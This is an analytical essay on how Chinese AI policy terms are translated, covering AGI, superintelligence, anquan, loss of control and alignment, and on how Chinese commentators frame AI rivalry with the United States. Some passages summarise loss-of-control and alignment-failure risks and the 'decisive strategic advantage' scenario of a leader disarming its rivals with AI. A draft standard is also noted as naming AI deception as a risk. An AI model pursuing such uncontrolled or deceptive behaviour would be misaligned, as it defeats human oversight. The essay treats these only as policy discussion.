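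The difference matters for the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which has a clause about exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reported this. Someone replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" was the better translation. A commenter in the same thread objected that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that a five-year plan carries more weight because its priorities usually feed into the criteria for promotion. The clause is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and follows a list of other technologies to encourage, including agents and embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world, for example in robots). The verb probably matters more than the noun, since "exploring paths" is a weak commitment under either translation.

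William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang think the difference between "AGI" and the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") is overstated. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose staff translate and analyse Chinese technology documents. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they listed the supposed difference first among the myths about Chinese AGI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

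CSET's own translators instead chose "general purpose artificial intelligence". In January 2025 they published an English version of journalist Yuan Yuan's interview with Zhu Songchun, who heads an AI institute at Peking University, as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025). A translator's note explains that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition, and refers readers to an earlier CSET report by Hannas, Chang and others for a fuller discussion. In the same month, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a third version, "general artificial intelligence", and defined it as the point where computers reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks.

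The translators' rule is a poor fit for the text they translated. Zhu wants a system that can complete unlimited tasks, notices by itself what needs doing, and makes decisions from its own values. He tests for it with a method modelled on the developmental tests doctors give infants. That is much closer to AGI than to a versatile tool. Hannas and Chang seem to be right that scientists like Zhu mean AGI, as does anyone who adds "AGI" in brackets. Their evidence is weaker for state plans, whose drafters may like a term that doesn't commit them to either meaning.

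People who use the same term may still expect different things. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu complains that most people use AGI as a fundraising term, and the newsletter adds that companies often lack a single internal definition of it. American companies have the same problem in English.

### 超级智能: superintelligence

Chinese writers use both 超级智能 and 超级人工智能 to mean superintelligence, sometimes in the same article. 超级 is an everyday prefix, as in 超级市场 (supermarket), and its meaning can be quite mild. For example, Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026) describes workers who use AI well as 超级个体 ("super individuals") in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI gets stronger, what do we need more of?"), an article in the Party theory magazine Hongqi Wengao.

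A People's Daily interview of 9 January 2026 gives a more demanding definition of superintelligence. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (彭飞、曾毅, 2026), begin by saying that people discuss AGI with enthusiasm but superintelligence with deep misgivings. Zeng defines AGI as an information-processing tool near or at the human level. He defines superintelligence as surpassing people in every respect and being close to a living being, which means it will develop its own consciousness.

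The usual English definition of superintelligence concerns only ability. A machine could plan better than any government without being aware of anything, and the concerns in the American essays would apply to it just as much. Someone who includes consciousness in the definition can dismiss the subject by denying that machines are conscious. Yang Jianlei comes close to this when he argues that AI has no life, independent consciousness or moral responsibility, and treats the panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding of the technology. Aschenbrenner could agree that AI lacks all three and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

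Some Chinese scholars distrust the term "superintelligence" (超级智能). In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas", 2026), Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) reports that they call it a new 话术, a word often used for a salesman's script. Yang thinks dwelling on this leads the discussion astray.

### 安全: safety, security and the Party

安全 (anquan) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese readers rarely need to choose between them, but an English translator does. Yuan Xiuyue (袁秀月, 2026), in *人工智能向何处去？* ("Where is AI heading?"), reports a speech that Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi called for a firm 安全 baseline and for AI to always remain under human control. In English, this 安全 would be "safety". He then objected to countries that stretch the concept of national 安全 and put their own 安全 above that of others. Here the word means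 "security", and Xi was probably referring to American chip controls.

The word also covers political security (政治安全), which officials use mainly to mean the security of Party rule. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's main intelligence agency, warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). An English headline about a Chinese official's "AI safety" worries could refer to threats to Party rule or to human extinction.

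Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks extreme risks are becoming a larger part of the meaning of the Chinese word for both "safety" and "security". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he translates it as "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant. His main evidence is a sentence from the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting in July 2024 that set economic and social policy. The official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The literal version sounds more like a plan for a regulator than the official one, which sounds like a general aim.

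Neither version shows which dangers the Party meant, so Sheehan looked at the sentence's context. It appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concludes that the clause refers to large-scale threats to the public, not to censorship. Later official commentary was mixed. One explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while a People's Daily article called for research on the safety and controllability of large models.

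Word order can also differ for Chinese and foreign audiences. In February 2025 China set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment gives its English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association and its Chinese name as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

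The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and Party language, doubts that "AI safety" means the same thing on both sides. Its researcher Alex Colville uses the example of a December 2024 pledge, the 人工智能安全承诺, in which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI and Huawei, proposed a system for testing their models. The English version translates the single term 安全 as "safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie saw the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and international developers about safeguards against catastrophe.

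Colville reads the pledge alongside standards that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2025. They require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, update them monthly, and guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards, and drafting had begun by February 2024, so Colville infers that they understood the pledge in the same way. He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's recommended some but also promoted official initiatives.

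The overlap in companies is weaker evidence than Colville suggests, because a company can test its model for forbidden opinions, as the regulator requires, and also test whether it would help someone make a weapon. The chatbots' answers show that the companies obey the censors, which Singer and Sheehan don't deny. Colville's argument about priorities is stronger. No company can legally launch a model in China until it passes the administration's standards, while the pledge is only a promise. An early draft of the technical standard mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and biological weapons, but the first draft of the national version left them out.

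Sheehan argues that 安全 has gained a new meaning, and Colville argues that the old meaning still comes first. These claims can both be true. Their remaining disagreement is about what the Chinese state wants, which a better translation would not settle. Hannas and Chang's opponents probably overestimate how much translation explains the disagreement about AGI and underestimate how much it explains the false agreement about safety.

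### 失控 and 可控: out of control, and under whose control

失控, an ordinary word for a car skidding or a crowd turning violent, translates "loss of control" well. Its opposite, 可控 (controllable), is harder to translate. Yang Jianlei calls for a path of AI development that is 自主可控, "independent and controllable", and complains in the same article that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. Control here means that foreigners cannot cut off the supply, so an AI system that nobody could switch off might still qualify if it ran on Chinese chips.

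Senior Party leaders have for years called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks the older uses refer to national security and sovereign control of the technology. In September 2021, a government expert committee used a different phrase, about keeping AI always under human control, in a set of ethical norms. The top leadership adopted that phrase in October 2023, when Xi included it in his Global AI Governance Initiative.

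By July 2026 the two phrases had become hard to distinguish. According to Yuan Xiuyue, Xi ended a sentence on preventing misuse with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's (新华社) *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), the state news agency's commentary on the same speech, repeats the sentence almost word for word but ends it with 确保人工智能安全可控, "ensure that AI is safe and controllable", evidently treating the two phrases as equivalent. This supports Sheehan's view that the official vocabulary has widened. Translators can therefore no longer assume that "safe and controllable" is only about sovereignty, although 自主可控 still is.

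### 对齐: alignment with whose values

In everyday Chinese, 对齐 means lining up the edges of a pile of paper or the margins of a page, and office workers use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. In AI it means getting a system to pursue what people intend, as "alignment" does in English. Zeng says in the People's Daily interview that the core risks of superintelligence are alignment failure (对齐失败) and loss of control (失控). A reader new to the subject might take alignment failure to mean a calibration error, so Zeng explains that even a small gap between the machine's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe.

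In both languages, the term "human values" leaves open whose values are meant. Xinhua's commentator wants to shape AI with 全人类共同价值, "the common values of all humanity", an official phrase that Chinese leaders prefer to "universal values", which they associate with Western democracy. The Cyberspace Administration's standards add core socialist values. A Chinese company that reports progress on aligning its model with human values may therefore mean that the model deceives users less, that it avoids forbidden opinions about Taiwan, or both. Developers can teach both behaviours with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this method to fail for superintelligence.

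### 智能爆发 and 智能爆炸: burst or explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The direct Chinese translation is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the word for a bomb exploding. The columnist Yu (余华莘, 2026) uses the term when summarising Aschenbrenner's forecast in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"), published on Sina Finance in August.

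爆发 has a looser meaning. It can describe a volcano erupting or a war or epidemic breaking out, but also an industry suddenly taking off, and Yang Jianlei uses it for the boom in deep learning. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, used 智能爆发 in an article that warned about human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) translates the term as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst". An "intelligence burst" means that AI gets much better very quickly for any reason, so these readers may miss the idea of AI that improves itself. The article's warning about survival is the same under either reading.

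### 竞争, 竞赛, 军备竞赛 and 博弈: kinds of rivalry

American essays mostly use "race", while Chinese writers choose among several words. 竞争 is the most neutral and also covers business competition. 竞赛 means a contest or race, including a school mathematics competition, in which several people can win prizes. 军备竞赛 is an arms race and nearly always a bad thing. Zeng, for example, says humanity must avoid one. 博弈 originally meant playing board games, and game theory is 博弈论. In politics, 博弈 suggests players who calculate each other's moves, none of whom has to lose everything.

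Zhou Li (周力, 2026) uses three of the four terms in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"). Zhou uses 竞赛 for both the race between models and the race to build infrastructure, uses 竞争 for the wider economic competition, and describes 博弈 as intertwined with cooperation. Translating all three terms as "race" would make the text seem to be about a single race, and would produce the statement that "cooperation and race are intertwined", which hardly makes sense.

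Yu's paraphrase of Aschenbrenner shows the change in the other direction. In *Situational Awareness*, democratic allies and authoritarian competitors are "each racing through the already-precarious intelligence explosion at breakneck pace". Yu writes that the build-up of computing power and energy opens a 国家级科技竞争, a "state-level competition in science and technology", and names no country in the sentence. This is accurate, but general enough that a reader could take it for a description of any industrial policy. In Yu's paraphrase, AGI also arrives by about 2030, three years after Aschenbrenner's date. The difference may be a mistake or an unacknowledged update. A Chinese reader who knew only this version would think Aschenbrenner is more cautious than he is.

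CSET's translation of the Zhu interview has the opposite fault. The Chinese headline means roughly "General AI is not only a technological competition but, even more, a fight over who controls the narrative". The English headline begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", although the Chinese one doesn't mention a race and Zhu argues that China should stop following an American story about AI. Later, Zhu quotes Mao Zedong's military maxim 你打你的、我打我的, literally "you fight your way and I'll fight mine". The translators rendered this as "you do you, and I'll do me", which removes the reference to fighting.

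DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford, first called China's 2017 AI plan the "Next Generation" plan. Its editors kept that wording until October 2018, when they changed it to the literal "New Generation", according to a note on DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

### One demand, translated there and back

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Peng Fei described this in People's Daily as an appeal to 暂缓 ("put off for the time being") the development of superintelligence. This wording is understandable because the statement allowed for an end to the ban, but it makes the prohibition sound like a postponement.

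A month later China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, printed excerpts from the interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The introduction mentions an open letter that called for a temporary "prohibition". The editors had restored the English word "prohibition" but kept the Chinese idea that it would be temporary. An American who read only this would probably think the letter sought a ban with an end date, which the signatories had not asked for.

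The excerpts themselves differ from the Chinese in smaller ways:

| Zeng's Chinese | Close rendering | China Daily |
|---|---|---|
| 第一性原理 | first principle | "first priority" |
| 典型安全问题 | typical anquan problems | "Typical security issues" |
| 更难以被人类控制 | even harder for humans to control | "less controllable" |
| 掌握先进技术的发达国家 | developed countries that have mastered advanced technology | "countries with advanced AI technologies" |

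In the first row, a "first principle" is what everything else follows from, whereas a "priority" can give way to another priority. The English in the second row splits one subject into two. Zeng uses 安全 for both the danger from superintelligence and privacy leaks, but these are translated as "safety" and "security" respectively. The last row changes who bears the greater responsibility. A Chinese reader will understand Zeng to mean the United States and its allies, because China officially calls itself a developing country. An American reading the English sentence would think Zeng also meant China.

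The Chinese interview uses 失控 ("loss of control") four times, twice in Peng's questions and twice in Zeng's answers. The English version never uses the phrase. China Daily labels its text as excerpts and leaves out all of Peng's questions, so this may be a matter of space, but the editors also cut the sentence in which Zeng names the core risks. Their headline, "Better slow than sorry", does give more prominence to slowing down than the original headline did, though. An American who read only the English version could conclude that People's Daily had not printed a warning about losing control of AI.

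American news is also sometimes translated into Chinese and back into English. On 8 September 2026, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI might destroy humanity. The Global Times retold the story in Chinese, and *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translated that report back into English three days after the original. In this translation, the researchers voice "chilling concerns", and a reader cannot tell whether "chilling" came from Axios, the Global Times or the translator.

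## How Chinese commentators describe competition with the United States

A Chinese writer who avoids the word "race" may still accept the American argument, and one who uses the word may mean something else by it. The argument has three premises:

- AI development has a finish line, usually AGI or superintelligence.
- Whoever crosses it first gains lasting dominance.
- China is running for it.

Someone who accepts all three claims will conclude that China would dominate the world if the United States slowed down. Rejecting any one is enough to avoid that conclusion, and a Chinese commentator can reject all three and still want China to beat the United States at something else.

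### Decisive strategic advantage

Security analysts call lasting dominance through AI a "decisive strategic advantage". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the reasoning behind it, largely from Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Amodei. On this reasoning, recursive self-improvement makes even a small lead keep growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences that can stop nuclear retaliation, and cyberattacks that can prevent it. These let the leader disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and force them to shut down their own AI programmes. The argument assumes that the leader can control its AI.

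Amadori and colleagues also quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Chinese companies were still in contention in July 2026, when the start-up Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion among analysts of Chinese technology, Aqib Zakaria said the release had shattered the illusion that the United States was pulling away. Jordan Schneider replied that Kimi still fell short of Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. Anthropic's prediction was about the generations of models after 2026, so it may still come true.

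Matt Sheehan doubts that any level of AI would permanently settle the competition between the United States and China. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), he accepted that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off holding back but neither wants to be the only one that does. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. According to Sheehan, people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

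*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports two further reasons to doubt that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before it becomes decisive. But the belief in decisive advantage is dangerous even if it is false, because a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might attack first in a crisis.

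### The official language of cooperation

Both governments published AI plans in July 2025. The first line of the American plan, *Winning the Race*, describes the United States as racing for global dominance. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan calls on countries to cooperate in developing and regulating AI. Beijing released it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in the city (CGTN, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance*, 2025). Leonardo Dinic wrote on the website China-US Focus that China might gain more influence abroad because its offer had fewer political conditions.

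In his keynote speech at the same conference a year later, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi Jinping (2026) said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not "a solo performance by a single country". This continues an older Chinese complaint about technological monopoly, though he didn't use the word "monopoly". He mentioned the United States only once, as the country where young scholars first proposed the concept of AI seventy years earlier. The Chinese text uses none of the usual words for rivalry, such as 竞争 (competition) and 博弈 (strategic rivalry), and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Development and Reform Commission, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread to many countries without any one country winning.

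Xi didn't mention a finish line, but he may still believe there is one. His objection to domination by one country is consistent with believing in decisive strategic advantage and fearing that the United States will get it first. The speech is better evidence that he wants to win over developing countries. He announced that the cooperation organisation had been established and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He said China would also set up AI application centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

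On ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang said that China's major AI documents had been making the same points about openness, and the same complaints about the United States, since about 2022. Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which promised an open China shortly before China began a campaign of economic pressure on South Korea. Zakaria thought the speech made most sense if Beijing sees AI as a normal technology, like the internet, which a country should spread as widely as possible while keeping it secure. Schneider said this view might be right, but might also prove spectacularly wrong in three months.

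### Looking beyond the race, in English

State publications for foreign readers criticise the race more openly than Xi did. *Beyond the AI race* (2026) is a China Daily article, reprinted by Tsinghua CISS, by Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xiao opens by citing Kimi K3 and DeepSeek in support of the impression that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers, then calls the question of who is winning important but incomplete. The article describes two competing visions of AI, one as a strategic asset that governments guard with export controls and alliances, and the other as a global public good. Xiao attributes the second vision to China and does not name who holds the first.

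This replaces a contest over models with one over visions, defined so that China wins. Xiao also proposes, more practically, that the two countries discuss safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication even while they compete.

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Liang (2026) asked in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* whether leading powers could compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation. The article appeared in Beijing Review, an English-language state magazine. Two weeks earlier, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who opposed a "winner-takes-all lens".

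Chinese state media take a different tone when celebrating a success for a domestic audience. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model in the months after its release. In February 2025, Xinhua said R1 had come out of nowhere (横空出世) and put China in the lead, with the United States following. A month later, it said the model had shattered the illusion that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. But DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800 chips, which the American company Nvidia had slightly weakened so that it could legally sell them in China. Engineers on Zhihu also celebrated R1, but noted that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

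### Di Dongsheng's plan for winning

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University who has frequent contact with government officials, openly wants China to win. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he likens the American approach to a Daoist's quest for immortality. He writes that Americans expect general-purpose models to have a sudden moment of enlightenment and become godlike, and that they hope to reach that moment before China does. He thinks it may never come, because AI could keep getting closer to that level without reaching it. He compares Chinese AI to an old craftsman who gets better at his trade in mines, ports, workshops and hospitals. One of his examples is a café inside a robotics company's factory, where two mechanical arms can make a thousand drinks a day.

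He believes that data and cash flow may decide the competition. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and whichever country's AI takes in their data and earns their money will improve faster. He therefore wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, from self-driving cars to military systems, at a loss if necessary. He compares the free release of Chinese models to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. Free models draw foreign developers to China's side and hinder American companies that hope for a monopoly.

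Di's theory resembles the American one more than his jokes about Daoism suggest. In both, being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Aschenbrenner attributes this to AI that does AI research, and Di to a growing number of customers. But customers can switch to another supplier, so a commercial lead is easier to lose than one that gives its holder the power to disarm everyone else.

The plan also has a weakness that Di doesn't discuss. If a hospital in Kenya downloads a free Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer in Hangzhou or Beijing gets neither the hospital's data nor its money. Free models may win goodwill and shape technical habits, but his theory depends on income and information from paid services. The models may not stay cheap to use. On ChinaTalk, Zhang pointed out that Kimi K3 costs more than earlier Chinese open models, and Zakaria guessed that an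 organisation would need a couple of million dollars of hardware to run it.

Some of Di's evidence is out of date. He argued that American AI was a bubble, partly on the grounds that some firms had found AI-written code less efficient than ordinary programming. A year later, Rendall and colleagues described AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. Di's remarks on talent were weak from the start. He thinks the Chinese have an innate ethnic gift for mathematics, and his evidence is photographs of Olympiad winners and AI research teams. He worries, more reasonably, that higher American salaries may draw the best Chinese researchers abroad, which he thinks could decide the outcome. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute for research on China, writes in her introduction to the translation that Xi's faith in AI as a cure for all the country's problems is "no less messianic" than the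 American faith in superintelligence. She adds that China may have its own AI bubble.

### Capitalist and socialist AI

The editors of *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横), a journal that many Chinese liberal intellectuals write for, accuse right-wing Silicon Valley investors such as Peter Thiel of playing up the rivalry with China to secure their own financial interests. The editors believe this has led to export controls abroad, deregulation at home and a rush to deploy AI with little regard for anyone's welfare. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates and summarises their commentary, which is about DeepSeek.

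DeepSeek, by contrast, showed that a company could make impressive progress with modest resources and give the results away. The editors hope that "collective action under socialism" can protect jobs and social bonds from automation. OpenAI had lobbied Washington to promote "democratic AI" and ban "authoritarian AI" from China. The editors argue instead that the real division is between AI captured by runaway capital and AI that is compatible with society.

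DeepSeek is an odd example to use in support of socialism, since it grew out of a hedge fund. The editors argue more convincingly that a monopoly on capital doesn't guarantee a monopoly on technology, which counts against the premise of lasting dominance. They also praise DeepSeek because schools, hospitals and factories can run its models themselves and worry less about privacy. That is good for the users, but running the models themselves would also keep their data out of Di's reach.

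### Rivalry under Trump

Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, says the AI contest between the two countries has widened with each American administration. In *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026) ("What difficulties does China face in competing with the US on AI?"), an interview with the Shanghai news site Guancha, Cai says that Trump's first administration targeted particular deals and companies, most famously Huawei. Biden's officials asked what limits AI capability, then restricted the whole process of producing it, from chip design to model training. In his second term, according to Fudan University's English version, Trump has moved on to competing for dominance of the global AI ecosystem. Cai says all three administrations agreed that China was America's most important strategic competitor in AI.

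In May 2025 Washington scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to much of the world, and issued new guidance on chips overseas. *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China*, from CICIR, a think tank linked to China's main intelligence agency, treated the change as a new phase of the same policy of containing China.

Several Chinese scholars think that American pressure helps China. Cai expects that a further crackdown on Chinese models would push their makers to stop chasing closed American models and compete worldwide with open ones. Di says the chip sanctions created a domestic supply chain. The economists Xu and Wang (2025), in *Will Trump Tip the AI Race in China's Favor?*, still describe the competition as a race and expect China to win it. In the version The Wire China published, they argue that Chinese internet platforms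 caught up with their American peers and then surpassed them, and that Chinese AI companies will probably do the same, thanks in part to Trump.

These predictions present China favorably, but DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips fits poorly with them. Guancha itself acknowledges that Chinese models still trail the best American ones. Other scholars hoped for less rivalry. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University wrote for China-US Focus that the world was big enough for both countries to prosper without a "vicious tech rivalry".

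### American accelerationism

Some Chinese writers attribute the American AI rush to accelerationism, the view that technological progress drives social change and that people should speed it up even if doing so breaks existing institutions. China Policy's *'accelerationism'* summarises an article by analysts at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, a government think tank, who discuss Elon Musk's support for Trump and warn of dehumanisation. China Policy thinks the article may also be a veiled criticism of Beijing, which treats technological supremacy as a patriotic duty. That is possible, since America is a safer target, but the article would read much the same if it were sincerely criticising only Silicon Valley.

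The legal scholar Ji Weidong (季衞東) asks whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0" for the digital age. The original was the free-market programme that international lenders urged on developing countries in the 1990s. Ji is fairer to the accelerationists than most critics are. He says they recognise the dangers of AI and have unusual ideas about handling them, which legal theorists have neglected.

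The translator Cowhig has translated several such texts into English, including an article on accelerationism in the American technology sector by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a collection of scholars' views on AI rivalry under Trump. Another is a Marxist critique of accelerationism from 2023, so Chinese interest in the subject began before Trump's second term. If these writers are right, American companies would be rushing to develop AI even if China had no AI industry.

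### Which premises survive in China

| Source | Is there a finish line? | Would the winner dominate for good? | Is China running for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | Not mentioned; AI is like electricity | Not discussed; no country should play solo | Not mentioned |
| Tsinghua CISS (Xiao) | Not mentioned | Not discussed | No, China wants to share AI |
| Di | Probably not | Possibly, through foreign data and revenue | Mostly not, but it should win world markets |
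| Lu (Beijing Cultural Review) | Not mentioned | No, DeepSeek broke the monopoly | No, investors play up the race |
| Xu and Wang | Not clear | Probably not, since leads change hands | It is in a race and likely to win |

None of these writers accepts the whole American argument. But only Di argues against the idea that the race has a finish line, and none of them examines whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They disagree with Aschenbrenner mostly about what AI is for, so the disagreement may not last if AI begins to look like a weapon.

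Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race to decisive superiority comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. He disputes that China is racing for such superiority, and according to Transformer, he warns that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He does find it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that a leader in AI could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely.

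The Chinese writers above support his claim if it is limited to superintelligence. Xinhua, Di, and Xu and Wang all want or expect China to pull ahead, but none of them says that China must build superintelligence first or live under American rule. The claim would be wrong about technological competition in general, which Chinese writers discuss all the time. Public writing also can't rule out a secret programme, so Rendall and colleagues are right to be cautious in saying that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

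Chan (2026) writes in *China Is Running Multiple AI Races*, a commentary for Brookings, that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency (getting more out of limited computing power), on adoption, and on putting AI into physical products such as robots. Chan thinks the Chinese companies do this partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants it. In April 2026, Chan testified at a congressional hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Several heads of Chinese laboratories say AGI is their goal, so his account describes the government better than the companies.

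### Competing hard without a finish line

A government that rejects the word "race" may still try hard to get ahead. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects China to "vigorously pursue AI competition". She sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and the new cooperation organisation as a way to steer developing countries towards it. She doubts that it will work, because China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology have not been very successful. Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would respect every country's digital independence. Her test case is Taiwan, which is building its own language model to avoid relying on Chinese ones.

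The speech makes this reading plausible. Training places and application centres are aid, but officials and engineers also learn to use Chinese systems through them. Vaid's report for the German broadcaster DW, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026), described the whole event as a challenge to American dominance. Xi's talk of a symphony is therefore not a promise to Americans that China won't compete.

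The Trump administration has moved closer to the Chinese idea of winning. Transformer reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Di has a similar goal for China. Both men want third countries as customers for their own country's technology, which doesn't require superintelligence.

That competition is real, but it doesn't justify the conclusion Americans draw from the three premises. A country that loses the Indonesian market for hospital software loses money and some influence, but it can try again with a better product. It therefore has much less reason to skip safety tests than a country that expects permanent defeat. Intense competition for customers can still weaken safety, because it also makes companies want to release their models early.

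### How each side misreads the other

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes the newsletter in which Lu's translation appeared. He finds the journal's comparison of American and Chinese AI "overly crude", and has written elsewhere that Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy. He calls this a misperception spiral, in which one government acts on an exaggerated idea of its rival's plans, and the rival takes that action as proof of its own fears.

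In its remarks on Peter Thiel, for example, the journal attributes both export controls and deregulation to one group of investors. According to Transformer, a different group, which included Eric Schmidt, the RAND Corporation and researchers worried about AGI, did much to bring about the chip controls of the Biden years. Nvidia lobbied against such controls, and Sacks, who ran PayPal with Thiel, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. A Chinese reader of the commentary would see a single plan and miss this disagreement.

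Americans make the same mistake about China. The crudest example is Sam Altman's 2017 claim that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". Di's essay could easily lead to another, since the translation is full of references to land grabs and counterattacks and Di knows officials. But the essay is one professor's advice, and he would hardly need to recommend selling at a loss if Beijing were already doing everything he wanted.

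Liu and Widder show how US chip controls keep the rivalry escalating. The controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, and DeepSeek trained a strong model on it. A US House committee treated this as a leak and a reason to tighten the controls, while Xinhua treated it as proof that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself.

Race language also makes it harder for people in China to argue for more caution. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US government published *Winning the Race*. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed to its first line and said it made arguing for safety guardrails in China very hard.

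## When and how Chinese laboratories and advisers expect AGI

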